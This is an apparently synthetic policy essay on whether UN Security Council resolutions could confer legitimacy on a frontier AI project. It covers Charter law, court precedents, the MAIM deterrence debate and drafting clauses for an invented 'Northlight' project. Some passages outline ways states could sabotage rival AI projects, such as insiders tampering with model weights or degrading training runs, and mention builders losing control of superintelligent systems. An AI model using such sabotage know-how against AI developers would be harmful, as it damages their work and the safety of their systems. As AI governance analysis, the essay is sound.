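# UN Security Council resolutions as a source of legitimacy for a frontier AI project

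## The Security Council and the idea of an approved AI project

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can recommend terms to governments in a dispute, order UN members to take or stop an action, and authorise force. Over eight decades it has sent peacekeepers, imposed arms embargoes and backed specific programmes run by individual states. A newer question is whether a Council resolution could similarly make a particular frontier AI project legitimate in the eyes of other states. A frontier AI project is an identifiable effort by a company, a state or a group of states to build AI at least as capable as any yet built.

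### How the Council decides

The voting rules are in *Chapter V* of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, which deals with the Council. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. Article 23 still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, but the People's Republic has held the Chinese seat since 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991. The elected members in 2026, all named in the United Nations (2026) record of the vote on Resolution 2826, are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

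Each Security Council member has one vote, and a draft resolution needs nine votes to pass. (According to the UN's note to the Charter, the threshold was seven of eleven until an amendment enlarging the Council came into force on 31 August 1965.) Except on procedural matters, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each of the five a veto, since a negative vote from any of them defeats a draft whatever its majority. By settled practice an abstention by one of the five does not defeat a draft, though what an abstention signifies is harder to say. On 7 April 2026 eleven members voted for a Gulf-led draft on the Strait of Hormuz, but it failed because China and Russia voted against it. The tally is in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Israel & the Middle East 2000-Present*.

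The nine-vote minimum gets less attention than the veto, but it also constrains the permanent members. Even if all five agree, they need the votes of four elected members, and any seven members can block a text by abstaining. A draft of 11 March 2026 urging a halt to hostilities in the Middle East won only four votes, so it would have failed even without the American veto that the Jewish Virtual Library lists.

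What the Council can do with nine votes depends mainly on which chapter of the Charter it acts under. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, it makes recommendations, such as urging two governments to negotiate or proposing terms. Under Chapter VII, once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can impose binding measures, such as embargoes and asset freezes, and authorise force. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. If two governments fell out over a data centre that one of them was building, the Council could recommend under Chapter VI that the builder admit inspectors. It could require this under Chapter VII if it found a threat to the peace. A party to a dispute must also abstain from Chapter VI votes on it. Read literally, this rule would keep both the United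 States and China out of a Chapter VI vote on a dispute between them over AI, but Council members have seldom applied it.

The Security Council's fifteen members vote on resolutions, which are numbered texts. The Council also issues presidential statements, which its president makes in its name once all fifteen members have agreed on the wording. The presidency changes every month, and Latvia held it in November 2026 (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council*, 2026). Because there is no vote on a presidential statement, members cannot abstain, and an elected member can hold up the text as easily as a permanent one. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported on 11 September that members were about to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, the first on that subject in five years, after reportedly tense talks over which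 groups to name and over new wording on technology. Governments do not generally treat presidential statements as creating legal duties. A statement in favour of an AI project would therefore have less legal weight than a resolution but would be better evidence that no Council member objected.

Statements that a few members make on their own account rank lower still and do not bind the Council. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, joined by France, Denmark and Greece, issued one on AI and international security. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that it takes no direct position on AI governance.

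### Why a project might want approval

A government does not need the Council's permission to train an AI model on its own territory. The reason to seek approval is how other governments might respond to the project. A proposal about sabotage gives the fullest account of these possible responses.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that no major power would allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and would do so if the threat failed. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and proposed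 that states deliberately manage it as a system of deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. American assurances that the system was only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. Even allies would have cause for alarm, since the builder might lose control of the system. Sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and disrupting a few choke points in the chip supply chain could stop work for months or years. The possible attacks escalate from covert interference through open cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres and wider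 hostilities. The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, as Hendrycks and Khoja admit, because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival attacks the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to keep competing in AI while deterring each other from what they called destabilising projects, which requires a way to tell which projects are destabilising. Their main marker is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis doubts that this marker will work. MIRI is a Californian group that favours halting frontier development. Capabilities tend to advance together, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better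 at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and its abilities can grow after training, when engineers give it new tools. A foreign intelligence service has even less information. A determined state could also approach the line in steps so small that none of them seemed to justify an attack. Abecassis also sees the plan as circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but without inspections a state cannot know when to carry out the threat.

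In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney make the same complaint about unclear red lines and poor visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with some vagueness. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and no rival has tested it. They add that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves room to react.

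The cyberattack comparison seems weaker than claimed. Everyone can see that a blackout has happened, but the automation of AI research is a gradual process inside a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the crucial part that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of this automation. If so, a state trying to identify when recursive self-improvement starts might have to choose a somewhat arbitrary point in the process.

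The danger of the confusion would depend on how far states would go. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they recall that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might do so again if the other side's AI were evidently improving itself fast. Protecting the project from sabotage would not obviously make matters safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

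Council approval could help here. Hendrycks and Khoja call for multilateral discussions to clarify red lines but do not name a forum, and the Council is an obvious candidate because the United States, China and Russia are all permanent members. A resolution could state publicly which project other governments had agreed to tolerate, and on what terms. That would help with one item on Abecassis's checklist for successful deterrence, that both sides know where the line is. A resolution alone would not help with another item, that someone can observe whether a state has crossed the line. For that, the terms would have to include inspection by people able to detect a recursion.

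### Three things "legitimacy" can mean

People who say that a resolution would make a project legitimate may mean any of three things. The first is legal authority, meaning that the project, or the privileges it claims, has a valid basis in law. The second is perceived legitimacy, a general belief among governments and publics that the project is rightful. The third is rival acceptance, the willingness of competing powers to tolerate the project.

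Legal authority, perceived rightfulness and rivals' tolerance do not always go together. A national project that breaks no treaty has all the legal authority it needs to operate at home, but a rival may still sabotage it. A valid resolution can also be a poor guide to what rivals will tolerate; Resolution 2826 passed with thirteen votes in favour while China and Russia abstained. People may even see the sabotage as rightful. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that opinion will come to accept efforts to disrupt one. They are replying to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who had described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". If opinion did shift as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a resolution approving a project would go against it.

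Legal authority, perceived legitimacy and rival acceptance are separate questions, and the evidence needs sorting among them before anyone combines it. The Charter's text and international court rulings bear on legal authority, but show very little about whether Beijing would tolerate an American project. Surveys and political theory bear on perceived legitimacy. The best evidence of rival acceptance is how states voted, how they explained their votes, and what they did afterwards. Past cases in which the Council approved a specific programme are the most informative, but also the hardest to interpret, because each involves all three questions.

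### What a resolution could do

A resolution supporting an AI project could forbid other projects, endorse the chosen one, or forbid interference with it. The Council could do any of these without the others, and their legal effects differ.

Forbidding other projects is the most ambitious option. The nearest worked-out model is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which states would locate and monitor existing AI chips and halt the advance of AI capabilities for everyone before anyone built systems able to automate AI research. A resolution that favoured one project would keep these measures but exempt that project, which would be much harder for states without an exemption to accept. The United States and China, two of the states most likely to be running a rival project, could veto it.

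Endorsement would require less of everyone. The Council would declare that a named project, run on stated terms, is consistent with international peace and security, and other states would remain free to build their own. This most directly addresses the problem of distinguishing tolerated projects from destabilising ones. However, it has a weakness particular to AI. As Abecassis points out, a system's abilities can grow after training, so the system the Council approved in January may be quite different by June. To be useful, an endorsement would therefore need to cover specified activities and include a review, not merely name a project.

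A ban on interfering with the project would conflict with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other, because vulnerability pushes states to accept inspection. Protecting one project would remove that pressure, unless the protection were conditional on inspection. The ban would also be hard to enforce. The Charter already prohibits missile strikes on another country's data centres in most circumstances, so the ban would mainly add protection against covert sabotage, which is hard to trace. MAIM's defenders say it works whether or not anyone can attribute the damage. Protection from sabotage may also matter less than it seems. Abecassis reports that in two series of tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued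 at a slower pace. He concedes that the sample is limited, and players in a game do not have a real war to fear.

By early December 2026 the Council had adopted no resolution of any of these kinds. *UN Security Council Resolutions*, a running list kept by the independent organisation Security Council Report, ends at Resolution 2829 of 29 September, and its last three entries extend existing sanctions and the mandate of an international force in Haiti. The Council did debate new technology on 24 November, when Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) mentions no resolution. An AI text reported the next day came from a General Assembly committee and, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), concerned non-military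 uses. It passed by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. In March, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) found that divisions among member states, especially the permanent members, had limited the Council's agreement on formal texts about any technology.

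## What the Charter and the courts allow a resolution to do

The Security Council has not adopted a resolution on AI, so any account of what one could do has to rely on the Charter and court rulings on other subjects. The Council's power to bind states is fairly clear, but it is much less clear what its approval would add to a project that nobody has forbidden.

### From a finding to a binding duty

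To impose a binding measure, the Security Council usually first makes a finding under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, such as that there is a threat to the peace. It can then impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications. If it considers those measures inadequate, it can turn to force by air, sea or land under Article 42. Before choosing either, it can call for provisional steps under Article 40 that do not affect the parties' legal claims. In a dispute over AI, that might be a ninety-day pause in training while diplomats negotiate over inspection.

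Article 41 predates the internet, but its wording is open-ended. A ban on selling advanced chips to a project would be a partial interruption of economic relations, one of the measures it lists. Security Council Report notes an argument that the article's phrase "other means of communication" covers digital networks, and another that Article 42 could extend to cyber operations. Article 48 lets the Council require all members or only some to act, so it could impose duties on just the few states that make advanced chips.

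Chapter VII also matters because its enforcement measures are exempt from Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. A government would surely put a data centre on its own soil in that category.

Article 103 strengthens the duty under Article 25 to carry out Council decisions, because it makes obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. The best-known test of the two articles together came from the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, which killed 270 people. An American grand jury indicted two Libyans, and the United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya refused, relying on the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against civil aviation, which allows a state to prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. On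 3 March 1992 it sued both countries at the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, and asked for an interim order to stop them from coercing it. The court's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992) sets out Libya's case against the United States.

The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Council adopted Resolution 748 under Chapter VII. The resolution required Libya to comply, imposed air and arms embargoes, and called on all states to follow it regardless of earlier treaties, contracts or licences (UN Security Council, 1992). On 14 April the Court refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that both parties had to carry out Council decisions, that this duty extended on its face to Resolution 748, and that under Article 103 the duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention. Any rights Libya had held in early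 March therefore no longer qualified for interim protection. The order was provisional, and the Court did not rule definitively on the resolution's legal effect. It decided in 1998 that it could hear the case, but the parties dropped it in 2003 before any judgment on the merits.

If the Council ordered states to stop supplying chips to unapproved AI projects, a government that had promised chips in a trade agreement would still have to comply, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaty obligations. However, Article 103 mentions only obligations, and a resolution that merely permits something imposes none. In *Al-Jedda* (2007) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, nevertheless gave priority to a Council authorisation that British forces in Iraq had relied on to detain a man without trial. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed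 in 2011 when it ruled on the same complaint, since the Council had not obliged Britain to detain anyone. An AI project that relied on permission alone would face the same disagreement over whether that permission overrides other treaties.

### How courts read a resolution

Not every paragraph of a resolution is legally binding. The test for which ones are comes from the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually known as the Namibia opinion. South Africa had stayed in Namibia after the General Assembly ended its mandate to govern the territory. In Resolution 276 the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that declaration.

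South Africa's defenders argued that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Court disagreed because Article 25 is outside Chapter VII and refers to the Council's decisions without restriction, and because Articles 48 and 49 would make enforcement measures binding even without it. Whether the Council has used its power to bind depends on the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help establish its legal consequences.

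On that test, the Court found that a paragraph beginning "calls upon" was binding on UN members. It gave weight to the preamble of an earlier resolution, which recalled members' obligations under Article 25. The duty applied even to states that had voted against and to those with no seat on the Council. Four of the fifteen judges voted against the finding on other states' duties, and Britain argued at the time that only a decision following an Article 39 finding could bind members generally.

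The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Chapter VI votes. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice also held that this rule applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists and that certain members are parties to it. The Council had listed Namibia as a "situation". If it listed AI the same way, the United States and China could both vote.

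The International Court of Justice set out how to interpret a Security Council resolution in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), its advisory opinion on Kosovo. The rules for interpreting treaties offer guidance, but a resolution is voted on by a single body and can bind states that had no part in drafting it. A court may therefore also need to consider what Council members said when the resolution was adopted, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN organs and affected states. If China voted for an AI resolution and told the Council that the resolution gave the project no exclusive rights, that statement would be evidence of what the resolution meant, but it would show only one member's understanding.

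A resolution with no fixed end date can stay in force for years. Resolution 1244 (1999) placed Kosovo under UN administration for an initial twelve months, to continue unless the Council decided otherwise. The Court found that the resolution was still in force when Kosovo declared independence in 2008, because it had no termination clause and had not been repealed. An AI approval drafted the same way could remain in force years after the system the Council examined had gone out of use.

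The majority also found that Resolution 1244 did not forbid the declaration, because it left Kosovo's final status open. They contrasted it with a resolution on Cyprus from the same month, in which the Council had specified the terms of a settlement. Four judges disagreed with the conclusion that the declaration broke no international law. *Kosovo Advisory Opinion*, a commentary on the ruling, says it is hard to deny that the Council had confirmed Serbia's claim to sovereignty. Under the majority's approach, a resolution approving one AI project would not outlaw others unless the Council explicitly prohibited them.

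### Whether frontier AI could be a threat to the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report describes the determination as political rather than strictly legal, which leaves the Council considerable latitude. The Council has found such threats in situations well beyond wars between states. In Resolution 2177 (2014), it determined that the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Such a finding need not lead to coercion, and in this case the Council called for aid and an end to general travel restrictions without invoking Chapter VII.

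The Council was more cautious about COVID-19. Resolution 2532 (2020) described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI, not Article 39.

For AI, the Ebola precedent would fit best after a disaster, such as an AI-run cyberattack that shut hospitals in several countries. A finding about frontier development in general would have to rest on a forecast. The Council has acted on forecasts before, most clearly in Resolution 1540 on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but its members have not always been willing to. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a draft resolution to bring climate-related security risks into the UN's conflict-prevention work. Twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against and Russia vetoed it. The opponents argued that climate policy belonged in forums where every state has a seat, and governments that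 dislike Council action on AI could make nearly the same argument.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) lists five practical gaps in the Council's readiness, one of which is that the implications of AI for Article 39 are underdeveloped. It would be odd for the Council to determine under that article that building frontier AI threatens the peace, and then approve a project to build it. The drafters of a finding in support of a project would do better to identify the threat as an uncontrolled race, or as sabotage and the fighting that might follow.

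### Legal limits on the Council

Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted a 1947 statement by the Secretary-General that these are the only limits on the Council's powers. The limits are loose. Article 1(1) requires the peaceful settlement of disputes to conform with justice and international law, but it does not extend this requirement to collective measures against threats. A state whose laboratories the Council had closed while approving a rival's might appeal to the principle of sovereign equality in Article 2(1), but the Council already treats states unequally by giving five of them permanent seats.

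Courts have accepted that the Council's powers have limits, but have not found that it exceeded them. In 1995 Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals chamber agreed to examine the question, and held that the Charter does not place the Council above the law and that an Article 39 finding must stay within the Purposes and Principles. But it ruled against Tadić because the examples in Article 41 are not a complete list, so the Council could lawfully set up a criminal court. By the same reasoning, an AI inspectorate would almost certainly be a lawful measure under Article 41.

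In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation as it applied to Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a Council committee had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. The EU had frozen his assets without giving him reasons or a hearing. The court reviewed only the EU's regulation, and its ruling did not affect the resolution's force in international law. An AI company whose assets the Council had ordered states to freeze might win a similar case. Germany, for example, would then still be obliged to the UN to freeze the assets, but could not do so through EU law until the company had a fair hearing.

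There is no regular way to appeal a Council decision. In the Lockerbie case, the majority of the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request because it found that the Council's resolution bound Libya, without ruling that the Court could not consider the question. The American legal scholar Thomas Franck took this to mean that the Court was softly asserting its power to review the Council. The General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did over Kosovo, but such opinions are not binding. The Court also presumes that a resolution is valid if the Council passed it according to its own rules.

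### Approving what nobody has forbidden

Council authorisation usually matters because it lifts a prohibition. Article 2(4) forbids the use of force between states, and a Chapter VII authorisation can make an otherwise illegal bombing campaign lawful. No comparable rule forbids training an AI model. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) found that most international AI initiatives were non-binding "soft law", and no general ban has followed. In its Kosovo opinion, the International Court of Justice reasoned that the declaration of independence did not violate general international law because that law contained no applicable prohibition on such declarations. By the same reasoning, a frontier AI project is already lawful, and Council approval would not make it more so.

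This is a serious problem for the idea that the Council could confer legal authority on a project, but there are two exceptions. The first is states' general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to injure other states. A host might breach that duty by allowing a project that was visibly about to cause a catastrophe. A Council endorsement would not clearly excuse the host, which would probably still be responsible for the damage. The second exception is a future treaty. Baker describes a possible regime under which a treaty body would have to approve advanced systems before training, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban the most advanced work outright. Under such a treaty, there would be a prohibition for Council approval to lift, and Article 103 would matter a great deal.

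Until then, a resolution could add most by imposing a duty on everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists ways to disable a rival's project without bombing it. Planted or blackmailed insiders could tamper with model weights (the numbers that training produces), training data or chip factories. Hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished system performs worse than its builders expected.

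Much sabotage of AI development may be legal. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examined sabotage of Chinese AI development and found that corrupting training data was unlikely to amount to a use of force. They also found that no rule of international law makes cyber sabotage wrongful as such. The main constraint is the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and whether it applies depends largely on the outcome the saboteur intends. States also disagree about whether remote interference short of force breaches sovereignty. According to Lawfare, Britain does not accept that sovereignty has become a rule against such interference.

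A Chapter VII decision would avoid these arguments. A state that tampered with the protected project would be in breach regardless of its intent, and no other treaty would excuse it. The Council would have to say whether the duty not to interfere covered spying. Rivals would probably insist on being allowed to spy, since intelligence would be one of their few ways to check what the inspectors told them.

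According to Corn and Jensen, Article 2(4)'s ban on missile strikes has three exceptions: the consent of the target state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack under Article 51. They think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The draft *International Agreement*, by contrast, cites Article 51 as the basis for "Protective Actions" against anyone credibly trying to build superintelligence in breach of its terms, including states that never signed. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the treaty's executive council would review each one. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise regard threats to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence as self-defence. Corn and Jensen's reading fits the text better. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and even lawyers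 who extend it to imminent attacks require an attack to be on the way, so a rival's growing capability is not enough.

A duty not to interfere could not remove the right of self-defence. Article 51 provides that nothing in the Charter impairs that right, and Article 103 cannot override it because Article 51 is part of the Charter. If the approved project's system crippled China's power grid with effects like those of a bombing raid, China could respond with force. But the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and lawyers have never settled how much Council action is enough. Bosnia complained in the 1990s that the Council's arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia prevented it from defending itself, and the embargo stayed in place until after the war. A state that struck an approved and inspected AI project would at least have to explain why it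 saw an imminent attack when the inspectors had not.

A project protected by the Council could also be attacked in a war that began for unrelated reasons. Iran has attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Under the law of armed conflict, the rules on how states fight, a data centre that serves an enemy's armed forces can be a lawful target. Just Security points out that these rules apply whether or not the resort to force was legal. If the Council protected a project without mentioning armed conflict, lawyers could dispute whether the protection still applied in wartime.

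### Three clauses for an invented project

Suppose that the United States hosts a frontier AI project called Northlight and offers to open it to international inspectors. A friendly Council member might propose any of these operative paragraphs, the numbered paragraphs that set out what the Council is doing:

> *Welcomes* the Northlight Project and the offer of the United States to admit international inspectors;

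> *Endorses* the Northlight Project as described in the annex, and *calls upon* all States to cooperate with its inspectors and to refrain from interfering with it;

> *Decides*, acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, that for two years, notwithstanding any earlier treaty or contract, all States shall refrain from damaging or covertly altering the Project's facilities, models or data and shall prevent such acts from their territory, and that the United States shall admit the inspectors described in the annex;

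The duties differ for China, for the United States and for a third state such as Malaysia, whose networks a saboteur might use.

| Clause | China | United States | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welcomes" | No new duty | No new duty; may withdraw its offer | No new duty |
| "Endorses and calls upon" | Probably no legal duty; political pressure to leave the project alone | Probably no legal duty; political pressure to cooperate with inspectors | Probably no legal duty; political pressure to cooperate |
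| "Decides, acting under Chapter VII" | Must not sabotage the project and must stop others doing so from China | Must admit the inspectors; must not sabotage the project | Must not sabotage the project and must stop attacks from its territory |

The welcoming clause would be evidence of the Council's attitude and little else. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that governments contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of state practice, when they repeat a concept across Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports. A single welcoming clause would be a small contribution to customary law.

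*Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (Cleobury, 2023) proposes something close to the endorsing clause. The major military users of AI would declare that humans will remain responsible for decisions, and the Council would then endorse the declarations. This is easier to negotiate than a binding text, but its legal effect is the hardest of the three to predict. Since the Namibia opinion, nobody can safely assume that "calls upon" creates no obligation. If the preamble recalled members' obligations under Article 25, other states could plausibly claim that the resolution bound China. Governments argued for years over a similar phrase in Resolution 2231, on Iran's nuclear programme.

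The Chapter VII clause would need an Article 39 finding before it to be secure. The clause also separates the ban on sabotage from the American duty to admit inspectors, so it would not release China from the ban if the United States shut the inspectors out. Under treaty law, a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend the agreement, but resolutions have no settled equivalent. China would therefore want the ban to last only while the inspectors certified that they had full access. If a private company owned Northlight, the United States would have to use its own law to make the company admit the inspectors.

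None of the three clauses would stop China from building a rival system.

### The dispute over Iraq

The problem with leaving a resolution's consequences unclear became apparent in 2003, over Iraq. In Resolution 678 (1990) the Council had authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive out the Iraqi army and restore peace and security in the area. After the war, Resolution 687 (1991) set the terms of a ceasefire, including Iraq's disarmament. In November 2002 all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1441, in which the Council declared Iraq in "material breach", gave it a final opportunity to comply, recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences" and agreed to meet again if inspectors reported obstruction. The Council did not say whether states could use force without another vote.

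Council members disagreed about what the resolution allowed. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, told the Council that it contained no "hidden triggers" but did not stop any state from acting to enforce earlier resolutions. China, France and Russia said jointly that it excluded any automatic use of force. When the United States and Britain failed to get a further resolution in March 2003, they argued that Iraq's breach had ended the ceasefire and revived the 1990 authorisation to use force. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised the prime minister on 7 March that there was a reasonable case for this view but that a further resolution was the safest legal course. Ten days later he presented the view to Parliament without his doubts, and the invasion began on 20 March.

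The revival argument looks weak under the method the Court later set out in the Kosovo opinion. Several permanent members had rejected automatic force when they voted, and a provision for the Council to meet again suggests that the Council expected to make a further decision. However, no court ruled on the invasion's legality. Secretary-General Kofi Annan called it illegal in 2004, and a Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2010 that the Council had given no adequate mandate, but both judgments came too late to affect the war.

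An AI resolution could cause the same problem, whichever side invoked it. If China sabotaged Northlight, the United States might claim that the Council's support for the project implied a right to retaliate. If the inspectors reported a concealed training run, China might claim that the approval had lapsed and that it could now attack. Drafters could prevent much of this by stating who decides that a breach has occurred, whether a breach ends protection automatically, and that nothing in the resolution authorises force without a further vote. But vague wording is often what gets fifteen governments to vote for the same text, as it did in November 2002.

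## Resolution 1540 as a model

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in April 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. It is the main example of a legislative resolution, which imposes general, lasting duties on all states instead of answering one crisis. When the Council was considering the draft, a year after the invasion of Iraq, governments again worried that someone might read a resolution as permission to use force. If the Council ever wrote rules for AI, its drafters would probably start from Resolution 1540.

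### What states must do

The preamble to UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) affirms that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the means to deliver them, is a threat to international peace and security. This Article 39 finding concerns a class of weapons and names no country.

The first three operative paragraphs contain the main duties. Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires each state to pass and enforce laws against these activities, and against attempting, assisting or financing them. Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials". States must account for and guard sensitive items, police their borders, and control exports, including transit, financing and brokering. Even a country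 that has never wanted such weapons therefore needs export-control laws, because a smuggler might ship centrifuge parts through its port.

Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt "appropriate" and "effective" laws, but the Council defined neither word. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* pointed out that each state decides for itself what those words require.

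In paragraph 4, the Council set up a committee of all fifteen of its members, at first for no more than two years, and asked states to report to it within six months. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters the rights and duties of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The NPT recognises only the five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states, so this paragraph also left their arsenals undisturbed. In most of the remaining paragraphs, the Council encouraged states to act. For example, it invited richer states to help poorer ones and called upon governments to inform industry of its obligations.

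A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition depends on authorisation rather than ownership or motive. An engineer at a private company that builds warheads for the American government is not a non-state actor while doing that job, but would become one by selling the designs without government authorisation.

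Resolution 1540 contains no list of permitted holders and does not endorse any weapons programme. State programmes fall outside its ban on private weapons only because of how its footnote defines a non-state actor.

### Seven months of drafting

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. According to Arms Control Today, his government took nearly three months to write a draft, another three to persuade the other permanent members, and one more to win over the rest of the Council. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the elected members did not see the text until the permanent five had finished with it. In February 2004, while the five were still negotiating, the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had sold nuclear technology abroad.

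China had the word "interdiction" removed because it distrusted the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led group of countries that had agreed to intercept suspicious cargoes, and did not want the Council to appear to endorse it. The final text calls instead for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". Pakistan, an elected member at the time, obtained an assurance that the resolution applied only to the future, which protected it from demands over Khan's past sales. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, also got an appeal to adopt arms-control treaties narrowed so that it covered only states that had already joined them. Germany and others wanted disarmament mentioned in the operative part but got it only in the preamble.

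Speakers repeatedly raised the fear of force when the Council opened the debate to other UN members on 22 April. Britain's Adam Thomson replied that the draft authorised no enforcement against anyone and that any such action would need a new Council decision, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Six days later all fifteen members voted in favour. The next day, an unnamed American official told Arms Control Today that a Chapter VII resolution was the toughest mandate the UN could give. The two descriptions are compatible, but sponsors can quickly shift their emphasis once they have the votes. No state appears to have relied on Resolution 1540 as authority for an attack.

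The permanent members agreed on Resolution 1540 more easily than they would on a resolution about AI, because all five already had nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by outlawing private ones.

### Whether the Council may legislate

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, had a forerunner in Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. Resolution 1373 required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and report to a committee. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* describes the 2004 resolution as mirroring that approach.

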